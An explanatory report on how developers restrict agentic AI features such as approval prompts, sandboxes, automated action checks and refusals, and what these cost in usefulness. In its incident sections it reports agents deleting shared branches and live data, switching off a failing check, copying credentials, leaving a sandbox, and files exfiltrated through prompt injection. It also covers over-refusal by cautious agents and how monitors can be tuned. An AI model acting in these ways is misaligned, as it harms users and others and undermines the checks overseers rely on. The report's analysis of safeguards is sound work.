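# Restrictions and safeguards on agentic AI features: why developers impose them and what they cost in usefulness

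## What are agentic features, and how can they be restricted?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can run a command on a computer, send a message, buy something or change a file, then use the result to choose its next action. Companies sell agentic features, which are product functions that let the AI take such actions, and place restrictions on them. A restriction is any limit that a developer sets on what an agent may do, including a safeguard that only slows or checks an action.

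The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the word "agent" has no settled definition. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, treats being agentic as a matter of degree. It describes a system as more agentic the harder its goals are, the more complex its surroundings are, the better it adapts to surprises and the less supervision it needs. Most restrictions deliberately reduce one of these qualities. Requiring the user's approval, for instance, makes the agent less independent.

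### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan, and repeats this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

Suppose a traveller has booked the same hotel room twice by mistake. She tells an agent to cancel the duplicate, let the hotel know and record the refund in her expenses spreadsheet. The agent plans the steps, which include cancelling the second booking, and starts by searching her inbox for the two confirmations. The dates match, but only the first booking is refundable, so the agent changes its plan and cancels the first. The booking site shows that a $180 refund will arrive within ten days. The agent emails the hotel to say that one reservation still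 stands, and enters the $180 in the spreadsheet as pending.

She typed one sentence, and the agent made several choices that she never saw. Most were harmless, but it could easily have cancelled the wrong booking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's internal incident log. A user told a coding agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. An agent could avoid such errors by asking whenever it was unsure, but Anthropic points out that stopping at every possible question would remove most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

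### Where a limit can attach

Anthropic divides an agent into four components, and a developer can limit any of them. The model supplies the intelligence, and training can teach it to pause when two bookings look alike. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and it might include a rule that the user must confirm any cancellation before it goes through. Tools are the services the agent can use. An agent with a read-only email tool could find the confirmations but not write to the hotel. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach from there.

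Limits at these four points differ in how firmly they hold. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls, which usually work, from deterministic ones, which ordinary software enforces the same way every time. Training is probabilistic, so even a well-trained model will occasionally fail to pause before an ambiguous cancellation. A network rule that allows access only to the booking site is deterministic and applies whatever the model attempts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, draws the same line between written instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, and permission rules, which the product itself enforces.

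The observing step of the loop needs particular care because much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that material to turn the agent against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, with the AI as the target instead of a person. In the hotel task, a message that appears to come from the hotel might contain text telling the agent to forward the traveller's other emails. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the problem is older than agents, but a chatbot misled by such text produces a bad answer, whereas an agent may carry out the instruction.

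How bad that would be depends on the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that a failure could do. For example, if the hotel agent went badly wrong once in 1,000 tasks and could lose at most a $200 booking, the expected loss would be at most 20 cents a task. If it had the same failure rate but could access a bank account holding $20,000, the expected loss could be up to $20 a task.

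The combination of access an agent has also matters. The Frontier Model Forum describes what security practitioners call the "lethal trifecta" as private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, all in one agent. The hotel agent has all three, because it can search the inbox, read messages from outsiders and send email. A developer could break the combination by letting it email only the hotel's address. This limit wouldn't interfere with the traveller's current task, but it would prevent the agent from emailing anyone else for her.

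### Six kinds of restriction

The bluntest restriction is to withhold the feature. The assistant reads both confirmations and tells the traveller which booking to cancel, but she cancels it herself. A developer can also withhold part of a product or a whole model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the product's tests and safeguards, says the company switched off memory when it launched an agent inside ChatGPT in July 2025, in case injected instructions could extract what was stored there. Anthropic says it did not release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model's blast radius was too large.

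A developer can instead release the feature and have the agent refuse certain tasks. The hotel agent might cancel the booking but decline to move the refund from one bank account to another. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company chose restrictions for an early browser agent. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying the wrong shoes is a nuisance, so the agent could make a purchase if the user confirmed it, but it refused to trade stocks at all.

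The third kind of restriction is confirmation through an approval prompt, in which the agent asks the user to allow or refuse an action before taking it. The hotel agent could search the inbox without asking, but it would stop before cancelling the booking, to show the user the booking number and the refund, and again before sending the email it had drafted. In some Claude products, users choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action. Anthropic also offers a version in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent acts. This might replace five interruptions with one, but the user is then approving a general strategy, which may not account for a cancellation fee that appears only on the last page.

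Some products require the user to watch the agent work. OpenAI says its "watch mode", which it applied to sensitive sites such as email, pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Our traveller would have to keep the page in front of her while the agent worked through her messages. She could catch a mistake as it happened, and she would still save effort, but hardly any time.

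Confinement requires no judgement about individual actions. The developer puts the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. An agent that manages hotel bookings might get access to only the booking site, the mail service and a single spreadsheet. It could still cancel the wrong room, but it could not touch the user's tax records. OpenAI's browser offers a tighter limit called "logged-out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, so it can compare hotels but cannot cancel a reservation.

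The sixth kind is an automated action check, a separate system that allows or blocks each action in place of the user. It would compare each action with the traveller's request, so it would allow "cancel this booking" and should block "cancel all upcoming bookings". In Claude Code, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, which Anthropic removed so that a persuasive justification could not influence the decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so the task can often continue without the user.

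Developers usually combine several of these measures. Against prompt injection alone, OpenAI used special training, automated monitors, confirmations, watch mode and limits on network access, and left out the memory function.

Most of these restrictions were proposed before agents became common consumer products. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues judged that systems like GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. To show what might go wrong, they imagined an agent that, told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They proposed that users approve high-stakes actions, that developers bar some actions entirely, that agents "time out" until a person reauthorises them, and that a second AI system monitor the first. They also foresaw that people who must approve many decisions would have less time for each, and that approval might become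 a "rubber stamp". They expected barred actions to make agents less useful, and warned that a second system could double the computing bill, which would tempt competing companies to skimp on monitoring. Governments have since taken up similar measures. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, advised organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access and to define checkpoints for human approval.

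### Defaults and fixed limits

Any of these restrictions can be a fixed limit or a default, which is the setting a user gets without choosing one and may be able to change. Shavit and colleagues suggested that agents start from common-sense assumptions, such as that users would rather not have their money spent, but that users should often be able to overrule these assumptions with a specific request. If the hotel agent asks before every cancellation by default, a traveller who trusts it can turn the question off, but she cannot turn on bank transfers if its developer has ruled them out.

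Claude Code has both approval prompts and automated checks. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes an earlier default, under which the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing anything. A year later, the company made automated checks the default on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves, or choose a bypass mode that lets the agent act without approval prompts or automated checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules, which forbid particular tools or commands, still apply in bypass mode.

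A limit can be fixed for some people and adjustable for others. For example, an employer can put a deny rule into settings that administrators can change but engineers cannot. Other limits are only partly fixed. The automated check in Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which Anthropic designed it never to approve. A user who wants such an action must leave the mode that uses the check or run the command in person. Whether a limit is fixed affects how much usefulness users lose. Someone who finds a default too strict can relax it and accept the risk, while someone who runs into a fixed limit has to do the job by hand, drop it or find another product.

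### False positives and false negatives

A safeguard that screens actions can mistakenly block a harmless one (a false positive) or allow a dangerous one (a false negative).

| | Safeguard allows the action | Safeguard blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** | Correct: the agent cancels the duplicate booking | False positive: the duplicate stays, and the traveller must step in |
| **Dangerous action** | False negative: the agent cancels a colleague's booking | Correct: the colleague's booking survives |

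The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions the safeguard blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The two rates have different denominators, which matters because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones in ordinary use.

A check might give every action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and block any action that reaches a threshold. If an agent attempts 990 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones, a threshold of 30 might block 99 harmless actions and miss one dangerous one, an error rate of 10% for each group. Raising the threshold to 70 might reduce the number of harmless actions blocked to 10, about 1%, but increase the number of dangerous actions missed to three, or 30%. Changing the threshold doesn't make the check better or worse at telling the two groups apart. Their scores overlap because some harmless actions look alarming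 (a cancellation destroys something) and some dangerous ones look routine (an email to nearly the right address), so any threshold produces some errors. At a threshold of 30, 11 of every 12 blocked actions are harmless, even though the check blocks only a tenth of all harmless actions.

The same tradeoff appears in practice. Anthropic tested adding a slower second check on actions that a quick first filter had flagged. The second check cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the false negative rate from 6.6% to 17%, though the false negative rates come from only 52 dangerous actions. Refusals involve the same tradeoff. OpenAI tuned its browser agent to be especially cautious at launch, and acknowledged that the agent refused harmless requests substantially more often than OpenAI's ordinary chat model did.

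A developer can sometimes reduce both errors by giving the safeguard better information, though added information can also increase errors. When Anthropic tried a check that saw only the agent's actions, not the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. A developer can also limit review to actions where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic let its agent read files and edit those in the user's project without review, since people can inspect and undo the edits, but sent commands that could do more damage to the check. In the hotel task, the same policy would review the cancellation and the email but not the inbox search or the spreadsheet entry.

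## What harms do developers say they are guarding against?

Developers say they restrict agents mainly because an agent may make a mistake or do something unwanted on its own initiative, an outsider may hijack it, its user may misuse it, or it may expose private data. In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic sorts security risks by whether they start with the model, an outside attacker or the user. Any of the three can cause a leak of private data, which is often harder to undo than other damage.

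### Mistakes and overeager actions

Many of the accidents that developers describe begin when a user gives a short instruction to an agent that has more access than the task requires. The agent fills in what the user left out, picks a step that looks helpful and carries it out before anyone checks. If the step deletes something, the user may be unable to recover it.

In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a software project, and engineers usually keep some on their own computers and others on a server shared by the team. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another case, a software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent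 tried again with the check switched off.

Anthropic separates overeager actions like these from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it found. An agent that makes an honest mistake has the facts wrong, and may believe that a shared database is a test copy. Better labels on the database would help with the honest mistake but would do little about an agent that knows what it is deleting and assumes the user won't mind.

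OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case involving GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time. A user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on shared hardware). The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model being eager to finish and reading instructions loosely, so that it assumes it may do anything that isn't clearly prohibited.

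To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI took real coding sessions from inside the company, cut them off partway and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue from the same point. An automated monitor then graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI calls the absolute rates low. The simulation was fairly realistic, since GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated session 42% of the time when asked to pick the real one from a pair, and guessing would give 50%. But OpenAI's staff mostly run the model at its highest effort settings, which the company suspects make it more persistent, so the rates may not apply to ordinary customers.

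*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from three developers after the model's release. Joey Kudish said the model finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested and deleted files from his home directory, which he restored from backups. Bruno Lemos said it emptied the tables of a live database. Matt Shumer said he lost nearly all the files on his Mac, and acknowledged that he had given the agent full access to the computer. These are the users' own accounts, and three complaints can't show how often this happens. They do show how much the damage depended on what the agent could access and whether the user had backups.

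### Prompt injection

A prompt injection can succeed even when the user's request is harmless and the agent understands it. The attacker can then use whatever access the user has given the agent.

Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, that an outside party reported to the company. Someone had placed a file with hidden instructions in the folder the user shared with the agent. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and sent them to an account the attacker controlled. The sandbox kept the agent away from the rest of the computer, as intended, but the agent still had access to the user's working files and to a connection that the product needed to run. Anthropic has since restricted that connection to the user's own session.

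The Cowork case shows why developers don't rely only on training models to ignore suspicious text. Confinement reduced what the attacker could take, and a tighter rule about where data could be sent would have stopped the theft even though the model was fooled. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents remember more between sessions. An instruction on a web page normally affects only the task in which the agent reads it, but one that gets into the agent's stored memory could affect every later task.

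### Misuse by the user

Some users intend to cause harm, and an agent can carry out long technical tasks for them that would otherwise need skilled staff. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state actors had used Claude to run a cyber-espionage campaign, according to Keegan in *Anthropic CEO Amodei asked to testify before Congress about Claude-powered Chinese cyberattack*. Anthropic said it detected and disrupted the activity.

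Approval prompts do not prevent this kind of harm, since the spy will approve every step. The developer has to refuse the task, monitor for it or keep the capability from people it does not trust. Those measures also affect honest users, because a security engineer looking for vulnerabilities in her own company's network asks for much the same things as an intruder. OpenAI said its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. It acknowledged that this caused friction for harmless users and let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

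Anthropic's definition of misuse also includes carelessness, such as running a destructive command that the user doesn't understand. The company tested one form of such carelessness in February 2026, when a researcher posing as a helpful colleague persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that would send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The employee meant no harm, but the instruction came from the user, so a safeguard that checks whether the user wanted the action would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have prevented the theft.

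### Exposure of private data

Data can also leak with no attacker involved. Users let an agent read widely because it needs context to do its work. The agent can then copy confidential material to a place where more people or programs can see it. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password for a code-hosting account, to an internal computing cluster. Another agent prepared to post a script to an outside sharing site to get help with debugging, though the user might have considered the script secret.

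Credentials need special care because they expand what an agent can access. OpenAI reports that a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, the agent searched the computer for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. This gave the user the desired result, but it also created a second copy of the credentials that the user hadn't agreed to, and anyone who broke into the second machine could use them. Even if a company notices a leaked token and cancels it, it can't recall a customer list that a stranger has already copied.

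### Likelihood times damage

Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of harm and the damage it could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while wider access keeps increasing the possible damage. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

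The risk from an agent's mistakes depends on both how often they happen and how much harm they do. For example, an agent that sorts a company's incoming documents might often put them in the wrong folder, but an employee could fix each mistake in a few minutes. An agent that pays invoices might almost never fail, but a single failure could send a large sum to the wrong account.

| | Sorting agent | Payment agent |
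|---|---|---|
| **Failure rate** | 1 in 20 tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| **Damage per failure** | $2 | $50,000 |
| **Expected loss per task** | 10 cents | 50 cents |
| **Expected failures in 10,000 tasks** | 500 | 0.1 |

The payment agent is 5,000 times more reliable than the sorting agent, but its expected loss is five times as high. It would also seem safer to anyone watching, because over 10,000 tasks it would have about a 90% chance of making no serious error, while the sorting agent would annoy people 500 times. A run without serious errors would therefore give a company very little evidence that it could safely loosen its controls.

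The two agents need different restrictions. Suppose each task saves an employee ten minutes, worth $5, and checking the agent's work takes one minute, worth 50 cents. Checking every sorted document would cost 50 cents a task to prevent at most 10 cents of damage. Checking every payment would break even only if the employee caught every error. A $500 limit on payments would work much better, reducing the expected loss from 50 cents to half a cent. If 2% of invoices were above the limit and an employee had to pay them by hand, the lost time would average 10 cents a task. Anthropic prefers containment for this reason, and says its engineers have put the most effort there.

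Better models may not reduce expected losses, because companies tend to give better agents more to do. If the payment agent became ten times more reliable and the company then let it handle sums of up to $1 million, the expected loss would double to $1 a task.

Anthropic adds that holding an agent back also means losing its benefits, which grow as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team. In the example, banning the payment agent would avoid an expected loss of 50 cents but give up $5 of saved time. Anthropic concludes that the case heavily favors adoption, provided that developers can make the products safe. The reasoning is sound within its limits, but Anthropic sells the agents and gives no figures for the benefit beyond saying that its own developers are more productive. The risks can also outweigh the benefits, as they did when the company held back Claude Mythos Preview.

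Multiplying the probability of an error by its cost gives an average loss, which doesn't show how large a single loss could be or who would bear it. A large company can easily absorb an average loss of 50 cents, but a small one might not survive the single $50,000 error behind that average. The person who saves time by using the agent may also not be the one harmed by its mistakes, as when it deletes a colleague's work.

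The likelihood of harm and the amount of damage also affect each other. An agent with access to more money is a better target, and attackers can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but around 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. More capable models also reach goals by routes that nobody thought to restrict. Anthropic says Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task, so a developer may underestimate the possible damage if it assumes an agent will stay within its intended limits.

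### Regulators, reputation and liability

Companies discuss legal and commercial reasons for caution more openly with investors than in their engineering posts and system cards. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned that a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

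The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its investigation followed several incidents in 2026 in which, Mint reports, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without authorisation during testing. On October 14 the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company, and Infobae notes that an investigation is not an accusation of breaking the law.

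The FTC has previously taken action against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency's interest in marketing suggests that developers also risk deception claims. A company could face one if it advertises that its agent always asks before spending money and the agent doesn't ask. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. If regulators applied that view more widely, developers could not avoid liability by explaining that the model was overeager.

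This pressure gives companies a reason to add safeguards, but it might also make them less open. The examples from Anthropic's internal log and OpenAI's account of the virtual machines are public because the companies chose to publish them, and lawyers may advise against publishing similar material in future.

Concern about reputation is harder to document, since few companies will say that they added a prompt to avoid bad publicity. When Shumer complained about his deleted files, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally offered to help, as Ticong notes. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the espionage campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025). In a poll that CBS News cites, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast.

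Liability has become most concrete in banking. In October 2026, large US banks found that customers were giving outside AI agents access to their accounts, often by sharing a password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that most of these agents were following their users' instructions, but some appeared to act without approval, such as by calling a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab moved to keep such agents out. Wells Fargo still allows them but puts the risk on the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

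Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* describes terms, effective November 24, 2026, that let the bank treat a request from an outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer. If a customer tells her agent to pay an $80 phone bill and it pays $800, the bank can say that she ordered the payment. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, customers are responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions, and those who withdraw an agent's access must keep proof that they did. Citi's customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the AI tool. However, Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that federal consumer protections may still cover some unauthorised electronic transactions.

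JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the result "a liability transfer", in remarks quoted in More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. The loss moves from the bank to the customer, and the terms don't make the agent's developer pay anything. The pressure on developers therefore comes mainly from customers, who have more reason to want an agent that asks before moving money or can't move it at all. Google and Anthropic have introduced read-only personal finance tools, which let the AI analyse spending but not make payments, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

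Agents could also cost banks money by moving customers' idle cash to accounts that pay better interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. The security concerns are real, since a bank can't easily tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer, but a ban on agents moving money protects the bank's cheap deposits as well as the customer's savings.

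### Are the most exposed companies the most careful?

A contributor from Decodo, a company that sells web-access tools, argues in an opinion piece for The Next Web that only the companies with the most to lose from lawsuits and bad publicity are willing to make their agents pause and consult the user before paying. The contributor infers this from Decodo's review of dozens of agents. Only three had documentation that described both a working checkout and such a pause, and all three came from Amazon or OpenAI.

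Three agents from two companies are weak evidence for this. Large companies also have more staff to write documentation, so a smaller company's agent might pause before a purchase without anyone having recorded it. In Decodo's own testing, the agent with the best documentation score got stuck on complex web pages, which is another reason for doubt. The piece appeared through a fee-based contributor programme, and it doesn't include the number of agents from equally exposed companies that lacked a pause.

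Meta is nearly as exposed as Amazon, yet Mint reports that the company promised to make a permission prompt clearer after a user's Muse agent accepted an offer for his keyboard that he had expected to approve himself. OpenAI's record is also mixed. It had given earlier models instructions to be extra careful about overwriting users' work, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, partly to make the model more autonomous. OpenAI reports that Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at leaving users' data alone but matched it at finishing tasks without unwanted overwriting. The company released Sol knowing that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed a user's intent, and advised people to supervise long coding jobs.

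Legal exposure may well make a company careful about letting agents make purchases, where the customer can identify the amount spent and when the agent should have asked for approval. It seems to have less effect on coding agents, whose users want them to keep working without interruption and often accept the risk themselves.

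## Which actions do consumer agents ask about, supervise or refuse?

The main consumer agents all stop before buying something, but their rules on messages, logins and background work differ. Since 2025, developers have loosened those other rules more than the ones on purchases.

### OpenAI's agents of 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI released a research preview of Operator, an agent that used websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the model on 100 prompts resembling what people might ask for, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors, eight of which a user could reverse within minutes. In the other five, which were harder to undo or potentially serious, it sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, ordered the wrong food and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

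None of these errors required an attacker or an unusual request, and a user might well have caught them if the agent had stopped one step earlier. OpenAI therefore trained Operator to ask before finalising anything that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. When a user told Operator to delete every email under one label, it found and selected the messages, then asked for approval before deleting them. The user only had to approve the deletion, so Operator still saved them most of the effort.

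On some sites, OpenAI wanted users to supervise the agent as well as confirm its final action. In email, Operator used a watch mode that kept the user present, because an agent working in an inbox could reveal private information before it reached that final step. Operator refused to make bank transactions or stock trades.

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator, its research tool and a terminal for running typed commands into ChatGPT agent. Watch mode now came on when the agent was logged in to a sensitive account, such as email or banking, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse account transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods. It also switched off memory and let the terminal download only images and certain datasets, such as official government ones.

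The limits on memory and network access made up for a weakness in the model. In OpenAI's hardest prompt-injection tests, which tried to make the agent fetch sensitive information, ChatGPT agent resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the later version of Operator. These tests covered the model alone, without the product's other safeguards, but they show why OpenAI didn't want the agent to have access to a store of personal memories.

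The early caution led to more needless refusals. On OpenAI's standard test of chat requests, Operator avoided them 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the company's ordinary chat model.

### What confirmation recall measures

OpenAI measures how reliably its agents ask for approval using confirmation recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent asks. Operator averaged 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories. ChatGPT agent scored 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It did better on critical actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to who can open a shared document and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

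Refusals were less reliable. ChatGPT agent refused 97% of prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones, such as account transfers. The later version of Operator had refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks. If ChatGPT agent failed to refuse a transfer, it would probably still ask the user to confirm it. That would help a user whose agent had misread the amount, but not a fraud victim who had been persuaded to send the money and would approve the transfer.

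Confirmation recall measures how often an agent asks before a risky action, but not whether the user notices an error. Suppose an agent asks before 91% of risky actions and its user catches half of the mistakes it asks about. Together they stop about 46% of mistakes. Perfect recall would raise that only to 50%, while a user who caught 80% of the mistakes would raise it to 73% with the same agent.

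OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by approximately 90%. Since Operator asks for confirmation in only 92% of the cases where it should, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes put to them to achieve that reduction. They could plausibly catch that many wrong dishes in food orders, since they know what they wanted to eat. They are less likely to catch that many reminders set one day off, especially if approval fatigue has set in.

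Recall also doesn't measure how many unnecessary questions an agent asks. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Suppose a week's work includes 100 actions that need confirmation and 900 that don't, and the agent asks about 91 of the first group and 300 of the second. Its recall is 91%, but about three in four of its questions are unnecessary. An agent that asked only the 91 necessary questions would have the same recall, so a company that published only that figure would hide the difference.

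### The agents of late 2026

Meta released Muse in the US in September 2026 and in the UK that November. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, the agent connects to email, calendars, shopping accounts and payment methods, and has its own cloud computer, so it keeps working after the user shuts her laptop. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that Muse can search, compare and plan by itself, but shows the user what it is about to do before it sends an email or buys something. The user must approve every purchase, but can let Muse do other tasks without asking again and choose how long that permission lasts.

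The default setting for Meta's AI agent, Muse, is "ask for some actions". According to Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, the agent is supposed to ask where consent matters and act alone when the risk is low. Users who don't trust it to tell the difference can switch to "always ask". They can also limit its access to each service, for instance by letting it read email but not send it.

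Muse also has an automated check on its actions. According to AI Central, a process called Sentinel, separate from the agent, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Meta says a separate security agent compares Muse's actions and outgoing information with the permissions the user has granted. This should stop Muse from exceeding its permissions, but it can't help users who have granted more than they realised.

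OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents that take on continuing responsibilities. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can work with more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI offered dots first to customers on its more expensive plans and later to ordinary subscribers.

Dots have built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Users can add Custom Rules that allow an action, require approval for it or block it. When an action could affect a user's accounts or share information, a further check called auto-review compares it with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. Users must always do some steps themselves, such as changing a password.

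Dots also look for useful work without being asked, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research a dot can read connected apps and save private notes, but it can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. Custom Rules can't override these limits, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

| Action | Operator and ChatGPT agent (2025) | Muse (late 2026) | Dots (late 2026) |
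|---|---|---|---|
| **Read** | Allowed, but the user must stay present on sensitive sites | Allowed in connected services, including in the background | Allowed in connected apps, including in the background |
| **Draft** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Send** | Asks | Asks, unless the user has given a lasting permission | Follows built-in rules and the user's own; barred during proactive research |
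| **Buy** | Asks; refuses regulated goods | Asks every time | Asks |
| **Transfer money** | Refuses | Asks, under the general rule for important actions | Automated check, plus built-in rules and the user's own |
| **Delete** | Asks | Asks, under the general rule for important actions | Automated check, plus built-in rules and the user's own |

For transfers and deletions, the entries for Muse and dots apply the companies' general rules, and either product may be stricter in practice.

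Anthropic's consumer agent, Claude Duet, also requires approval for each payment. It won't trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves. OpenAI set much the same fixed limit on transfers in 2025. xAI's Grok Bot is instead supposed to hand control of the computer to the user for payment confirmations, passwords and verification codes.

### Why the lines fall where they do

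Whether someone can undo an action explains much of the table. The user can delete a bad draft but can't take back an email the recipient has read. Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions by Muse Wonder, a model it plans to use in Muse, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

Reversibility doesn't fully explain when agents ask, though. Muse asks about every purchase, even of items such as shoes that a shopper can usually return. But it lets users indefinitely authorise messages that give a stranger a home address, which can't be undone.

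Part of the reason is probably that purchases are easy to ask about. The item, price and shop fit on one screen, and the user can tell at a glance whether they are right. Purchases are also rarer than messages. At ten seconds per approval, someone whose agent makes three purchases and sends 60 messages a week would spend 30 seconds on the purchases and ten minutes on the messages. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful with money, because customers charged for something they didn't want will demand a refund.

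Effects on other people also matter. OpenAI's three critical categories in 2025 were financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to document permissions. Each gives someone else money, information or access, which they may act on before the user notices a mistake. A traveller can correct a wrong date that an agent puts in her private notes, but if the agent emails that date to her hotel, the hotel may give her room to another guest.

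Passwords also get special treatment, because anyone who can read a person's email can often reset that person's other passwords. Meta says Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in email for users who connect their accounts. Meta also keeps passwords in a separate store, and Muse can use them to log in without the AI model seeing them.

Proactive research is limited because the user hasn't requested it. If a user tells a dot to cancel a booking, auto-review can compare the cancellation with her request, but there may be no instruction to compare with when the dot finds something to do by itself. Restricting the dot to reading and notes leaves the decision to a person. Tom's Guide reports that one early tester's dot noticed he had forgotten to invoice a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after he approved.

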